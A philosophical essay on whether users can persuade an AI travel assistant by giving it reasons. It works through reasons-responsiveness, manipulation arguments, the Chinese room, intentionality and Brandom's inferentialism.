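The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. In the chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, they propose as a first approximation that a person has "guidance control" over an action if it comes from the person's own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism. So far, "mechanism" has meant a brain or a program, but Fischer and Ravizza use it to mean the process that actually leads to the action, such as deliberation. A brain or a program can contain many such processes.

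Fischer and Ravizza test the process that produces an action, not the whole person, because of cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Frank Zappa is happily playing the banjo. Jerry Garcia, in this story a benevolent demon, wants him to go on and will take control of him if he shows any sign of stopping. Garcia never has to intervene. If Jimi Hendrix had walked in and asked him to play guitar, Zappa would have wanted to oblige, but Garcia would have kept him on the banjo. So Zappa would have played the banjo whatever reasons anyone gave him, yet he is playing it for his own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed the process that actually produces the music, leave out Garcia, and ask how that process would have responded to Hendrix.

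The travel assistant could be in Zappa's position. Suppose a bus company has secretly installed a filter that changes any recommendation of the train into one of the bus. A user shows the assistant the notice, the assistant recommends the bus, and the filter changes nothing. Without the notice, the filter would have put the same answer on the screen, so a test that looked only at the screen would show that the notice made no difference. A test that left out the filter would correctly show that it did.

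Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three grades of responsiveness:

- A mechanism is *strongly* reasons-responsive if, were it to operate when there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason, choose accordingly and do otherwise.
- It is *weakly* reasons-responsive if, with the same kind of mechanism operating, there is at least one possible scenario in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises it, and the agent does otherwise for that reason.
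- It is *moderately* reasons-responsive if it is regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, and at least weakly reactive to them.

Anybody who knowingly does wrong falls short of the strong grade, so it is too strict a requirement for responsibility. The weak grade is too lenient, because someone whose sensitivity to reasons is very limited or plainly mad can still reach it. Fischer and Ravizza therefore settled on the moderate grade, which separates receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one has recognised.

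Receptivity is "regular" if the reasons an agent would recognise form a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows the agent's values and beliefs. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson 2012) gives the example of Eric, who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket but doesn't see one in a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000. Eric recognises a real reason but doesn't understand what makes it one. Reactivity is "weak" if the agent would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible scenario. This requirement is much less demanding, and Fischer and Ravizza chose it because they think a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any that it recognises.

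The mechanism must also be the agent's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, this means the agent has taken responsibility for it. She sees that her actions affect the world, accepts that other people may properly hold her to moral expectations, and has come to these beliefs in an appropriate way, without brainwashing or trickery.

### From a compulsive to a travel assistant

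A man who washes his hands forty times a day may know that they are clean and that his skin is bleeding. He recognises these reasons to stop but can't act on them, so he is receptive to reasons without being reactive to them. But he would probably leave the sink if the house caught fire, and if so, he counts as weakly reactive. Alfred Mele raised this objection to Fischer and Ravizza's theory using the example of an extreme agoraphobic, who would be responsible for staying at home under that theory. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* responds by dividing sufficient reasons into weakly and strongly sufficient ones and refining the reactivity requirement to match.

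Fischer and Ravizza consider a similar case, an addict who would turn down his drug only if an unusually strong reason gave him extra energy or focus. They say a different mechanism would then be operating. Michael McKenna objects that they have no basis for saying so, since the same mechanism might react only to strong reasons. It seems better to treat reactivity as a matter of degree, as Coates and Swenson do. They compare two people who promise to collect a friend from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia is depressed and couldn't get off the couch, while Thomas wanted to watch a film he had already seen. Either would have left home to escape a fire or collect a million dollars. Coates and Swenson look for the scenario closest to the actual one in which the person acts on a sufficient reason. The further away that scenario is, the less reactive the person, so the hand-washer, whose scenario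 is very far away, is only slightly reactive.

A weak-willed person, unlike a compulsive, would act on a reason to do otherwise in many similar situations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Matilda is enjoying a dance so much that she wouldn't stop waltzing for $100, though she would for $1,000 or more. If somebody told her that her mother had been badly hurt, she might say that she ought to go and then carry on dancing. She recognises that reason but doesn't react to it, and her reactions to other reasons make enough sense for her to count as moderately responsive. McKenna and Paul Russell both find it odd that we blame Matilda for ignoring her mother's injury but judge that she was in control by how she would have reacted to other reasons.

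The definitions are harder to apply to a thermostat than they seem. When the room is warm, there is sufficient reason not to run the furnace, and the thermostat doesn't run it. If switching off the furnace in a warm room counts as recognising a reason, the thermostat is weakly reasons-responsive. But it clearly isn't regularly receptive, because it responds only to the temperature of a metal strip. It will heat an empty house all winter, and it will switch off the furnace in a freezing room if a candle is warming the strip.

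A chess program responds to reasons within chess. It will give up a pawn to save its queen and give up its queen to force checkmate, a pattern that anyone who knows the aim of the game can follow. It recognises nothing outside the game, so if its opponent were having a heart attack, it would go on looking for the best move. It isn't moderately reasons-responsive, because it recognises no moral reasons, and nobody can put a consideration to it except by moving a piece.

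A travel assistant that can also book tickets is open to a much wider range of considerations, because users can put them into words. A user might mention the price, a wheelchair or a sick daughter, or admit to using someone else's card, which is a moral reason not to make the booking. Whether the assistant is regularly receptive depends on how it handles related messages. If it drops a £60 coach when the user can spend only £50, but keeps recommending the coach when the user can spend only £40, it has Eric's problem.

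It is less obvious what to hold fixed in this test. If we hold fixed the model's weights and any standing instructions from its developers, which is the natural choice, then a new message counts as a new reason and an edit to the weights creates a new mechanism. But the same mechanism then processes both the notice and the meaningless string, so a mechanism that responds to reasons can still change its answer for no reason. Fischer and Ravizza rely on examples to decide when two mechanisms are the same, and they give no general rule that would separate the processing of the notice from the processing of the string.

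### Whether statistical correlation rules out responding to reasons

Sekatskaya thinks current language models already meet the weak standard. Critics often object that a model merely predicts text, and she answers that this confuses what training rewards with what it produces. If the most efficient way to predict text is to build an internal model of how the world works, training may well produce one, and for a functionalist a system that uses such a model in the right way is thinking. Natural selection likewise produced people who can do long division without selecting for that ability. She supports the claim with research that found states inside language models corresponding to concepts such as honesty and risk, and with work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on "J-space", an internal workspace through which the models they studied route multi-step problems before writing anything.

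She also argues from behaviour. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict, for example when a friend asks for an opinion of his mediocre novel. She thinks no fixed rule can handle such cases, so a model has to work out what the user wants and weigh one aim against another. She sees no reason why a system that can respond to somebody else's reasons shouldn't respond to its own. That last inference is hasty. A system might track a person's reasons only as facts it can use, as a con man tracks how much a widow loves her grandchildren.

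Sekatskaya also says that weak responsiveness is enough, for people and for machines. Fischer and Ravizza found this standard too easy to meet. An assistant that took account of cancelled trains only on Tuesdays would meet it, because there would be some scenario in which it recognised a sufficient reason and acted accordingly. Her evidence might support something stronger, but we can infer very little from her conclusion about whether a user could reason with the assistant on other days.

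In an appendix replying to compatibilists, Keshet doesn't dispute their account of free will but denies that language models satisfy it. He says that models don't evaluate reasons, recognise them as reasons or endorse what they write, and that their behaviour is governed by "statistical correlations rather than reasons-responsive control".

If Keshet's "rather than" means that a full statistical account of a model leaves no room for responding to reasons, his argument depends on the displacement thesis, applied to statistics instead of nerve cells. The thesis is no more convincing in this form. People who understand that cancelled trains don't run will also show a strong correlation between reading about cancellations and taking buses, and we would doubt that they had understood if they showed none.

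Keshet could instead mean that models have learned the wrong correlations, such as "cancelled" appearing near "train" and "bus". This claim doesn't require the displacement thesis, and it may be true of some models. But it is about how particular models treat particular reasons, so pointing out that all models predict the next token can't establish it. Keshet does offer one example that researchers could check. He says a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. Researchers could show the model both passages and see whether it can reconcile them.

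Given the rest of his paper, Keshet is best read as claiming that nothing a model processes means anything to the model, so it can't recognise a reason as a reason. This claim doesn't need the displacement thesis either, since he allows that physical processes might realise the kind of meaning he has in mind. His reply then depends entirely on his view of meaning, and the remark about correlations adds no support of its own. The thermostat example shows why somebody might want a condition of this sort. Without some account of what recognising a reason involves, anything that reliably covaries with one kind of fact could count as recognising reasons.

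Loose use of the term "responsiveness" has also led people to count responses to things that aren't reasons. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave language models moral dilemmas, added details such as a personal relationship or social pressure, and treated suitable changes in their judgements as evidence of compatibilist free will. But social pressure isn't usually a reason to change a moral judgement, unless it shows that the people applying it know something relevant, so a model that gave in to it might be showing a lack of the free will Porter was looking for.

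### Being persuadable and being responsible

Fischer and Ravizza proposed conditions for responsibility, and several of them have no bearing on who can be persuaded. A man who sees no reason to care about anyone's suffering may fail their requirement about moral reasons, but a shop assistant can still persuade him to buy a warmer coat by mentioning the forecast. He can also be persuaded without having taken responsibility for the way he thinks. If the aim is only to change a belief, he doesn't even need to be reactive. Matilda's friend persuades her that she ought to leave by telling her about her mother, even if Matilda stays on the dance floor.

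Persuasion requires more in one respect. Matilda is weakly reactive because she would leave for $1,000, but whether her friend has persuaded her to leave depends on whether she reacts to the news about her mother. Likewise, whether the notice persuaded the travel assistant depends on what the assistant did with that notice, and its good record with other messages doesn't settle this.

Keshet's requirement that an agent endorse its outputs as commitments also applies mainly to responsibility. A person can learn from a notice that a train isn't running and go to the bus stop without agreeing to answer to anyone for doing so.

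### Pereboom's four cases and Mele's zygote

Even a perfectly responsive assistant would get its values from its developers. If a user persuades it to look harder for a bus by explaining that she will otherwise miss a funeral, the developers made it responsive to reasons of that kind. One might conclude that whatever a user does with the assistant is really indirect manipulation by the developers.

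Philosophers have used the same thought against compatibilism about people. They describe someone who meets all the compatibilist's conditions for responsibility only because others have manipulated him, and claim that he isn't responsible for what he does. They then argue that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person whose actions are determined. Derk Pereboom's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, has four cases. In each, a man commits murder after reasoning in a way that meets the compatibilist's conditions.

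1. Manipulators stimulate his brain electronically and so cause each of his decisions from moment to moment.
2. Manipulators programmed him long ago with the psychology that would lead to the murder, and he has lived an apparently normal life since.
3. The people who brought him up indoctrinated him intensively from early childhood.
4. He grew up normally, in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks the man with the electronically controlled brain clearly isn't responsible. He finds no relevant difference between that man and the one the manipulators programmed in advance, or between programming and intensive indoctrination. He thinks the best explanation of why these men aren't responsible is that causes beyond their control determined what they did. The same is true of the man who grew up normally, so Pereboom concludes that he isn't responsible either.

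In Mele's "zygote argument," the goddess Diana creates a zygote in a deterministic world. She designs it to grow into a man, Ernie, who will do one particular thing at one particular time thirty years later. Bernie came into existence in the usual way, is just like Ernie, and does the same thing. If Ernie isn't responsible because of how Diana made him, and their histories don't differ in any relevant way, then Bernie isn't responsible either. Mele takes no side on compatibilism. Diana is a better model of a software developer than Pereboom's brain-stimulating manipulators are, because she doesn't interfere with Ernie after creating him.

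### Machines whose makers chose their goals

Courtenage (2023) argues in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that designing a machine is like covertly manipulating a person. In his example, X wants Y to harm Z. X might secretly block every option that would spare Z but let Y choose among the rest. Y could still be responsible, because he might choose something he really wants to do. X might instead alter Y's beliefs and desires so that Y can't conceive of doing anything except harming Z. Courtenage holds that Y is then not responsible, although he does what he wants. Robert Kane calls this second method "covert nonconstraining control", and Courtenage thinks a design controls a machine this way by fixing what the machine will seek and how it will choose.

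Companies also have designs, in the form of charters and policies, but most people are willing to blame a company. Courtenage says this is because a company consists partly of people, who can change its goals because of values they hold themselves, while no part of a machine is a person. He doesn't think randomness helps, since the designers decided that the machine would use it. Being able to rewrite its own code wouldn't help either, because the machine would judge its design by standards that came from that design.

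If the point about rewriting code holds, it also applies to people. A woman who gives up her parents' religion does so with habits of thought that she partly learned from them, yet people don't usually say that her parents manipulated her into leaving. The exemption for companies also depends on their members having wills of their own, which Pereboom disputes.

Courtenage allows one exception, in which designers give a robot only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, along with a rough definition of happiness, and leave it to learn the rest from happy people. A design this weak might leave the robot free enough to be responsible, although he doesn't say where the threshold would lie. It isn't clear whether a language model's design is weak in this sense. Courtenage says that a design must assure the makers that the machine will achieve their goal, an assurance that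 developers of language models have trouble getting. But a model isn't necessarily free because its developers fail to control it, just as a clumsy hypnotist may leave his subject with a compulsion that neither of them wanted.

Other writers on robot responsibility usually name some capacity that robots lack. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), point out that engineers can always promise to build that capacity into the next generation. So they grant robots consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on their values and adopt the ones that reasons best support. They argue that such a robot still might not be responsible, because engineers gave it these capacities. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) repeats the argument and concludes that a robot's history would deprive it of autonomy.

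The argument relies on another of Mele's examples. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day because she values philosophy above everything else. Beth had different values until brainwashers secretly replaced them overnight with Ann's. The two women are now psychologically alike, but Mele regards only Ann as autonomous. He argues that the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to evaluate her new values, which she can't shed.

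Beth had such a capacity before she was brainwashed. A robot that engineers build with certain values never had an earlier capacity for them to bypass, so it seems more like Ernie, and Mele thinks a compatibilist ought to say that Ernie is responsible. Language models complicate the comparison. Developers first train a model to predict text, which may already give it some ability to assess arguments, and then adjust its weights to make it helpful. If the second stage changes what the model values without using that ability, it is a little like Beth's brainwashing.

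### How compatibilists answer

Harry Frankfurt thinks that if a manipulator gives somebody a whole new character, that person is responsible for what he does with it, since all of us owe our characters to "circumstances over which we have no control". In his view, responsibility depends only on the person's present psychology, not on how he came to have it.

Other compatibilists think responsibility depends on an agent's history, just as whether a banknote is genuine depends on where it came from. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, calls theirs a "soft-line" reply, on which some manipulated agents are responsible but others aren't because they fail to meet a plausible compatibilist condition. Fischer and Ravizza can say that Beth never took responsibility for the mechanism that the brainwashers installed. Ishtiyaque Haji says that a child whose sweetness was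 beaten into her doesn't act on values of her own. Sekatskaya similarly suggests that future digital agents could change freely as long as the changes came from within and fitted a stable core of values and dispositions.

A manipulator can also supply the right history. Pereboom's manipulators could program a man to grow up, reflect on himself and take responsibility for how he thinks, as Fischer and Ravizza require. Anyone who relies on history must then either add another condition or agree with Frankfurt that this man is responsible. Fischer tries to soften the result by saying that the men in Pereboom's first three cases are responsible but not blameworthy. Frankfurt's view is simple, but it implies that Beth is already as answerable for her new values in the morning as Ann is for hers, which seems harsh.

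### Showing a timetable to an indoctrinated person

We can find out whether a user can persuade the travel assistant without settling this dispute. Suppose Beth, on the day after the brainwashing, plans to take the 3 pm train to a philosophy conference. A colleague shows her a notice that the operator has cancelled it, and she takes the bus. She is going to the conference because of the brainwashers, but they didn't make her choose the bus, and she would have taken the train if the notice had been about a different one. The colleague persuaded her. If he had hypnotised her into boarding the bus, he would have manipulated her. He could also have persuaded or manipulated Ann in these ways.

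The origin of a system's values is therefore a separate question from how a later influence works on it. In Dretske's terms, the developers are a structuring cause of the assistant's answer, because they made it a system that responds this way to news about trains. The notice is the triggering cause. Calling the answer indirect manipulation by the developers treats the structuring cause as if it were the triggering cause. The developers had probably never heard of this train, and they didn't decide that the assistant would recommend a bus that afternoon. Diana did decide in advance what Ernie would do, but if her plan works by having him read a timetable and draw the right conclusion, he still learns from the timetable.

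Pereboom's series of cases also looks different when the question is persuasion. The man whom manipulators programmed years ago can read a notice that his train isn't running and take the bus because of it, and so can the man who was indoctrinated as a child. The case in which manipulators cause every decision as it occurs is less clear. If they would have sent him to the bus whatever the notice said, it didn't persuade him. But it may have persuaded him if they merely keep his own reasoning going, and that reasoning would have led him elsewhere after a different notice. Pereboom may be right that constant control and programming in advance don't differ in how they affect responsibility, but they can differ in whether the notice affects the man's decision.

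People already keep these questions apart when they think about real lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Gary Watson's discussion of Robert Alton Harris, who murdered two boys and had grown up amid almost constant abuse and cruelty. Readers who learn about his childhood often become less sure how much to blame him. Watson is careful not to suggest that this childhood left Harris unable to act as a responsible agent, and it would be strange to conclude from it that nobody could have told him when a train was leaving.

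A system's values affect what anyone can persuade it of. Someone brought up to believe that a certain newspaper always lies won't accept its report that a train isn't running, though he may believe the notice at the station. Changing the values themselves is usually harder. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's beliefs, becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing and ends up a peace activist. They wonder whether a robot could change in a similar way. Even if its values were fixed, a robot could still be open to persuasion about routes and timetables, as the son was throughout his years as a mercenary.

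Developers could also build in a preference that serves them and not the user. Suppose they have trained the assistant to favour one bus company because the company pays them. The user with the notice can still persuade it that the train isn't running, but it may not change its recommendation when she points out that a rival's bus is cheaper and leaves sooner.

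## Whether a program can grasp a reason as a reason

A sceptic can give up the argument from mechanism and still deny that anybody can persuade the travel assistant. On this view, some physical systems, including human brains, respond to reasons, but programs lack something needed to do so. Philosophers disagree about what is missing. A program's states may mean nothing to it, or it may be unable to take one thing as favouring another, to answer for what it says, or to feel anything.

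If people can be persuaded without meeting a proposed condition, persuasion doesn't require it. It also matters why a program would fail to meet a condition, because engineers can change how a program is organised but can't stop it from being a mechanism.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument about meaning comes from John Searle's 1980 article "Minds, Brains, and Programs". Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a closed room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and follows its instructions to choose which characters to pass out. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the questions mean. A computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

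Suppose someone passes a notice in Chinese into Searle's Chinese room, saying that the 3 pm train isn't running, and the characters he passes out recommend the bus. Searle has produced good advice without learning anything about a train, so the notice seems to have persuaded nobody.

Searle thought that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that running a program could supply those powers. But he never said exactly what those powers were, which makes it hard to tell whether a given machine has them.

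The usual answer is the systems reply. Searle is only one part of the system, as a processor is one part of a computer, and perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Nobody expects a single nerve cell in the passenger's brain to understand the notice. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

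But if someone asked a man who had done this about the 3 pm train in English, he would say he knew nothing about it. If they asked in Chinese, he would answer that the operator had cancelled it. His English answers are evidence of what the English speaker understands, but it isn't obvious that they are also evidence of what, if anything, the source of the Chinese ones understands. His ignorance is therefore poor evidence that nothing in him understands Chinese, though this doesn't prove that anything does.

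The story also leaves out what is in the rulebook. If it holds a stored reply for every possible conversation, like Block's machine, most people will agree that there is no understanding. If following it means keeping a record of which trains run where and revising it as messages arrive, they may be less sure. Searle meant his argument to cover every program, but imagining a complicated program is a poor way to judge whether it understands. A man doing one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token of output from a language model with 100 billion weights that uses each weight once per token.

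### Meaning for the system itself

Keshet updates Searle's complaint, focusing on "intentionality", the philosophical term for the way a thought is about something. A woman who looks into a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer showing 22°C has only derived intentionality, because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who read it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake.

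His main argument concerns transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models.

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to things.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to take their actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
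5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

He supports the first premise by contrasting someone who deliberately deceives with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame the deceiver because the lie expresses a commitment, however bad, and the seizure doesn't.

Someone can accept all of this and still think that users persuade the travel assistant, since a system doesn't have to be fit for blame to be persuaded. The challenge to this view comes from the claim in premise 4 that nothing a model processes means anything to it. If that claim is true, the news about the train could change what the assistant writes, but the assistant could not grasp that there is no train.

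Keshet gives several grounds for this claim. Training rewards a model for matching statistical regularities in language, not for truth. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held that signs get their identity from their differences from other signs, and Keshet thinks that models capture these differences without reaching what the signs refer to. He also relies on Searle. But training can produce more than it rewards, as Sekatskaya pointed out about prediction. Saussure's point also applies to the signs people use, so it can't by itself show that a user of signs has no access to the world.

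The thermometer is a more persuasive example, because its reading doesn't affect what the thermometer does. The travel assistant is different, at least if the notice puts it into a state that makes it drop the train, look for a bus and refuse to sell a ticket for the 3 pm, and if it reverses all this when the operator reinstates the train. The state has these effects whether or not anybody interprets it. A functionalist can say that the state is about the train for the assistant because it has this kind of role.

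Keshet replies that "functional equivalence at the level of input–output behavior" doesn't show that a system's states are meaningful to it. He is right, and Block's machine is a good example. But functionalists also sort states by what they do inside the system, including how they affect one another, so his reply doesn't address most of what they claim. Keshet could say that even the right inner organisation isn't enough, but he would then have to explain what else a state needs to be meaningful to a system. His remark that a thermometer doesn't experience temperature suggests that the answer might be consciousness.

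His argument does not depend on mechanism. It is also compatible with people being persuaded by words they don't fully understand. A passenger who hears that the catenary is down and no trains can run may not know that a catenary is the set of overhead wires that supplies the power. She relies on railway engineers for the meaning of the word, and still has a good reason to take the bus. She must understand some of the words herself, though, because the announcement could hardly persuade her if "train" and "run" meant as little to her as "catenary".

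Other sceptics base meaning on a speaker's intentions. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if someone produces them with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have, though people can still gain knowledge from what models write. Even if this is true, it applies only to a model's output. The cancellation notice already has a meaning, because railway staff wrote it. Whether the assistant can grasp that meaning depends heavily on which theory of meaning is right. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, describes how theories based on intentions, causal links, biological function and social practice each set different requirements. A language model might easily meet one theory's requirements but not another's, so no single theory justifies much confidence in either answer.

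### Pictures, actions and feedback

In 1990, the psychologist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty that he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition would lead to more characters, never to what they stand for. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

Many models now also train on images and sound. Keshet thinks this changes little, and cites studies in which such models described things that weren't there because they relied too much on text and too little on the images or sound. This is decent evidence about those models, but the problem is a matter of degree, and engineers can reduce it. Suppose a user writes that the 3 pm departure is on time but attaches a photograph of the board, which shows it as cancelled. An assistant that ignores the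 photograph has the problem Keshet describes, but one that notices the conflict and asks about it doesn't, at least in this case.

Searle thought that adding equipment to a computer would not give it understanding. When critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, he answered that the camera would only send it more symbols, and that the man in the room could process these without knowing where they came from. But a brain also receives only nerve impulses from the eyes and ears, not the objects themselves. If those impulses can connect a brain to the world because of what causes them and how the brain uses them, Searle needs a further argument to show that signals from a camera can't do the same for a program.

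Acting exposes a program to facts in a way that pictures don't. If an assistant tries to book the 3 pm train and is refused, the refusal reflects a fact about the railway, regardless of what anybody has written about it. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes current language model agents as able to pursue complex tasks and adjust their plans in response to feedback. If developers also train a model on whether its bookings succeed, the results strengthen or weaken its inner connections, as food did for Dretske's rat. The assistant receives the refusal as text, but so does a passenger using a booking website.

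It is less clear that a system must act to respond to reasons. Sekatskaya observes that every animal capable of rational planning can also start a sequence of actions, whereas a language model can analyse a plan in depth and do nothing. She concludes that the two abilities go together in animals only because of how animals evolved. People who are completely paralysed can change their minds after hearing a good argument, although they learned what words mean before they became paralysed.

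### Taking something to favour an act

Even if the assistant understands that there is no train, it might not see that this counts in favour of the bus. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, applies the distinction between explanatory and motivating reasons to robots. Oversleeping can explain why someone missed a lecture without being a consideration they acted on. It becomes a motivating reason if they go to the doctor because they keep oversleeping. There are plainly reasons why robots behave as they do, including their programming and what is happening around them. Sandis asks whether a robot can also act on something that it takes to favour the act.

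Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave a well-known negative answer in 2015, as part of a case against autonomous weapons. Even if such weapons might one day make moral decisions as well as people do, they argued, the weapons couldn't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death, so using them would be wrong unless other considerations outweighed this objection. They compared the weapons to a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets but out of hatred, and to a sociopath unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such men on purpose, even if they killed only legitimate targets.

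Purves and his colleagues used two accounts of what it is to take something as a reason to argue that machines can't act for reasons. On Scanlon's account, a person who takes something as a reason has an attitude much like a belief that it counts in favour of the act. On Mark Schroeder's, the thing strikes her as salient, so that she finds herself thinking about it when she considers the act. Purves and his colleagues held that an AI system can have neither attitude. This is easier to accept of the weapons they had in mind than of language models, which, unlike those weapons, can play chess, diagnose an illness and pass for a person in conversation. Anyone who wants to apply the argument to language models therefore needs to say more.

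Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls the argument unsound. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that soldiers often fall short of the ideal, and prefers a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason to a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. It also suggests that a weapon's actions may directly express its commanders' reasons. These replies may succeed in defending autonomous weapons, but they mostly leave open whether a machine can act for reasons of its own. The idea about commanders also fits the travel assistant badly, since its developers had never heard about the cancellation.

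Scanlon's and Schroeder's accounts can both sound more demanding than they need to be. A woman talking on her phone may see on the departure board that her train is cancelled and turn towards the bus stop without forming the thought "this counts in favour of the bus". We would still say that she took the bus because the train was cancelled. She treats the cancellation as a reason if she would turn back on noticing that the board showed yesterday's trains, and if she would warn a friend heading for the same platform. She would also ignore the board if she had only come to the station to buy a newspaper. A program could do these things if it were organised in the right way. Anyone who thinks the program would still not be taking a reason to favour something has to say what more the woman did.

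Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, doubts that any of this applies to the opaque machine-learning models that institutions use to classify things. If a reason has to be a cause or disposition of the right kind, it is unclear how such a model's inner states could amount to a view about what counts in favour of what. If explaining someone's reasons means showing what seemed good about the decision from their point of view, the model must have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and the person explaining must be able to answer accurately when asked why the decision seemed right. This argument is convincing for a program that only sorts loan applications. A travel assistant, however, at least appears to have a recognisable concern, getting people to where they are going, and users can ask it why it chose the bus. Its reply won't settle the matter, because models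 sometimes give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer.

Graff, in *Decision-makers without Reasons*, goes further and argues that AI systems have no moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's term for the shared background of activities that gives words their meaning. He adds that they lack the skill of seeing what is morally relevant in a new situation, which nobody can write down as rules. An assistant might well misjudge how much a user would give up to get to her sister's funeral, but it needs far less of our form of life to see that nobody can travel on a train that isn't running. Graff himself thinks that systems that respond to the morally important features of a situation may be feasible in limited domains.

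Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted citizens to act from principles of justice and "not merely in accordance with" them. They think the difference lies in how a citizen would behave if circumstances changed. Someone who follows fair rules only while it suits him will abandon them once his side gains power, while someone who acts from the principles will keep to them. Researchers could test a system for this by putting it in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe that today's systems are fully capable of acting from principles. But they think it's unfair to demand proof of a machine's motives because, as Kant said, people can't be certain even of their own.

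Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right to look at changed circumstances, but reliability alone isn't enough to show that a program grasps a reason. They list internal checks that block rule-breaking actions among the things that could make a system reliable. Suppose such a check blocks every attempt to sell a ticket for a cancelled train. The assistant will then always comply, although the cancellation may play no part in how it chooses what to sell, just as with the bus company's secret filter. They also point out that researchers can alter a model's inner activity to find out which premises its conclusion depends on, and this is a better kind of evidence.

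### Answering for what one says

Philosophers who think of reasons as part of a social practice are the most likely to reject all this as beside the point. Wilfrid Sellars argued in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) that when we say someone knows something, we are placing them in what he called the logical space of reasons, of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing an inner state.

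Robert Brandom developed this into a theory of meaning called inferentialism. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things doesn't grasp the concept, because it has no idea that a red thing must be coloured or that it can't be green all over. For Brandom, making a claim means taking on a commitment, and other people keep score of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to say. A notice from the train operator entitles a station guard to say that the 3 pm isn't running, and saying it commits him to the claim that nobody can leave on that train. If he then tells someone to hurry for the 3 pm, people can demand that he take back one of the two statements.

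Many who apply this theory to language models in 2026 conclude that the models don't take part. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving as the rule requires. People teach children to speak by treating them as answerable for what they say, but Sambrotta thinks training gives a model only statistical norms about which words go together, even when people rate its answers. On this view, models produce a simulation of assertion, or a "degenerate" speech act that looks like a claim but commits nobody to anything. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar view from the work of Jürgen Habermas. He says a chatbot adapts to what users type but doesn't reflect on its own norms and change its behavior because of them.

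Muhammad ran a small test of this question in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. He took a short answer by one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He then pushed the discussion towards morally loaded words and told the model to suppose that a study had contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it didn't clearly withdraw what it had said. He concludes that such explanations are tools within our space of reasons and that models are not yet unambiguous participants in it. This is a good way to test the claim, but one answer from one model can't support much, and some people would fail the test too.

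Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's theory to argue the opposite in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*. He holds that the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't disqualify them as rational agents, and that any AI system able to offer reasons and ask others for theirs can belong in the space of reasons. The title of a blog post about the philosopher Pete Wolfendale, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, suggests a position in between.

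Fenoglio holds that taking part in a practice depends on a system's standing in it, not on clever behaviour, so he would say that Marchettoni is looking for the wrong thing. He says that however capable a model becomes, people decide whether its output is correct and bear the consequences of relying on it, and the output doesn't count until someone takes it up. On his account, no experiment on a model could show that it had undertaken a commitment, and he says he intended this consequence.

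Fenoglio may be right about commitment, but persuasion seems to be different. Societies that kept slaves often refused to let them testify, so their word had little or no official standing. Slaves could still be persuaded, and their owners knew it, which is partly why some owners kept abolitionist pamphlets away from them. Fenoglio could answer that enslaved people gave one another the standing their owners denied them. That is true and important, but it is hard to believe that a pamphlet could persuade a man only because other people elsewhere were keeping track of his claims. It could persuade him because he could follow its argument.

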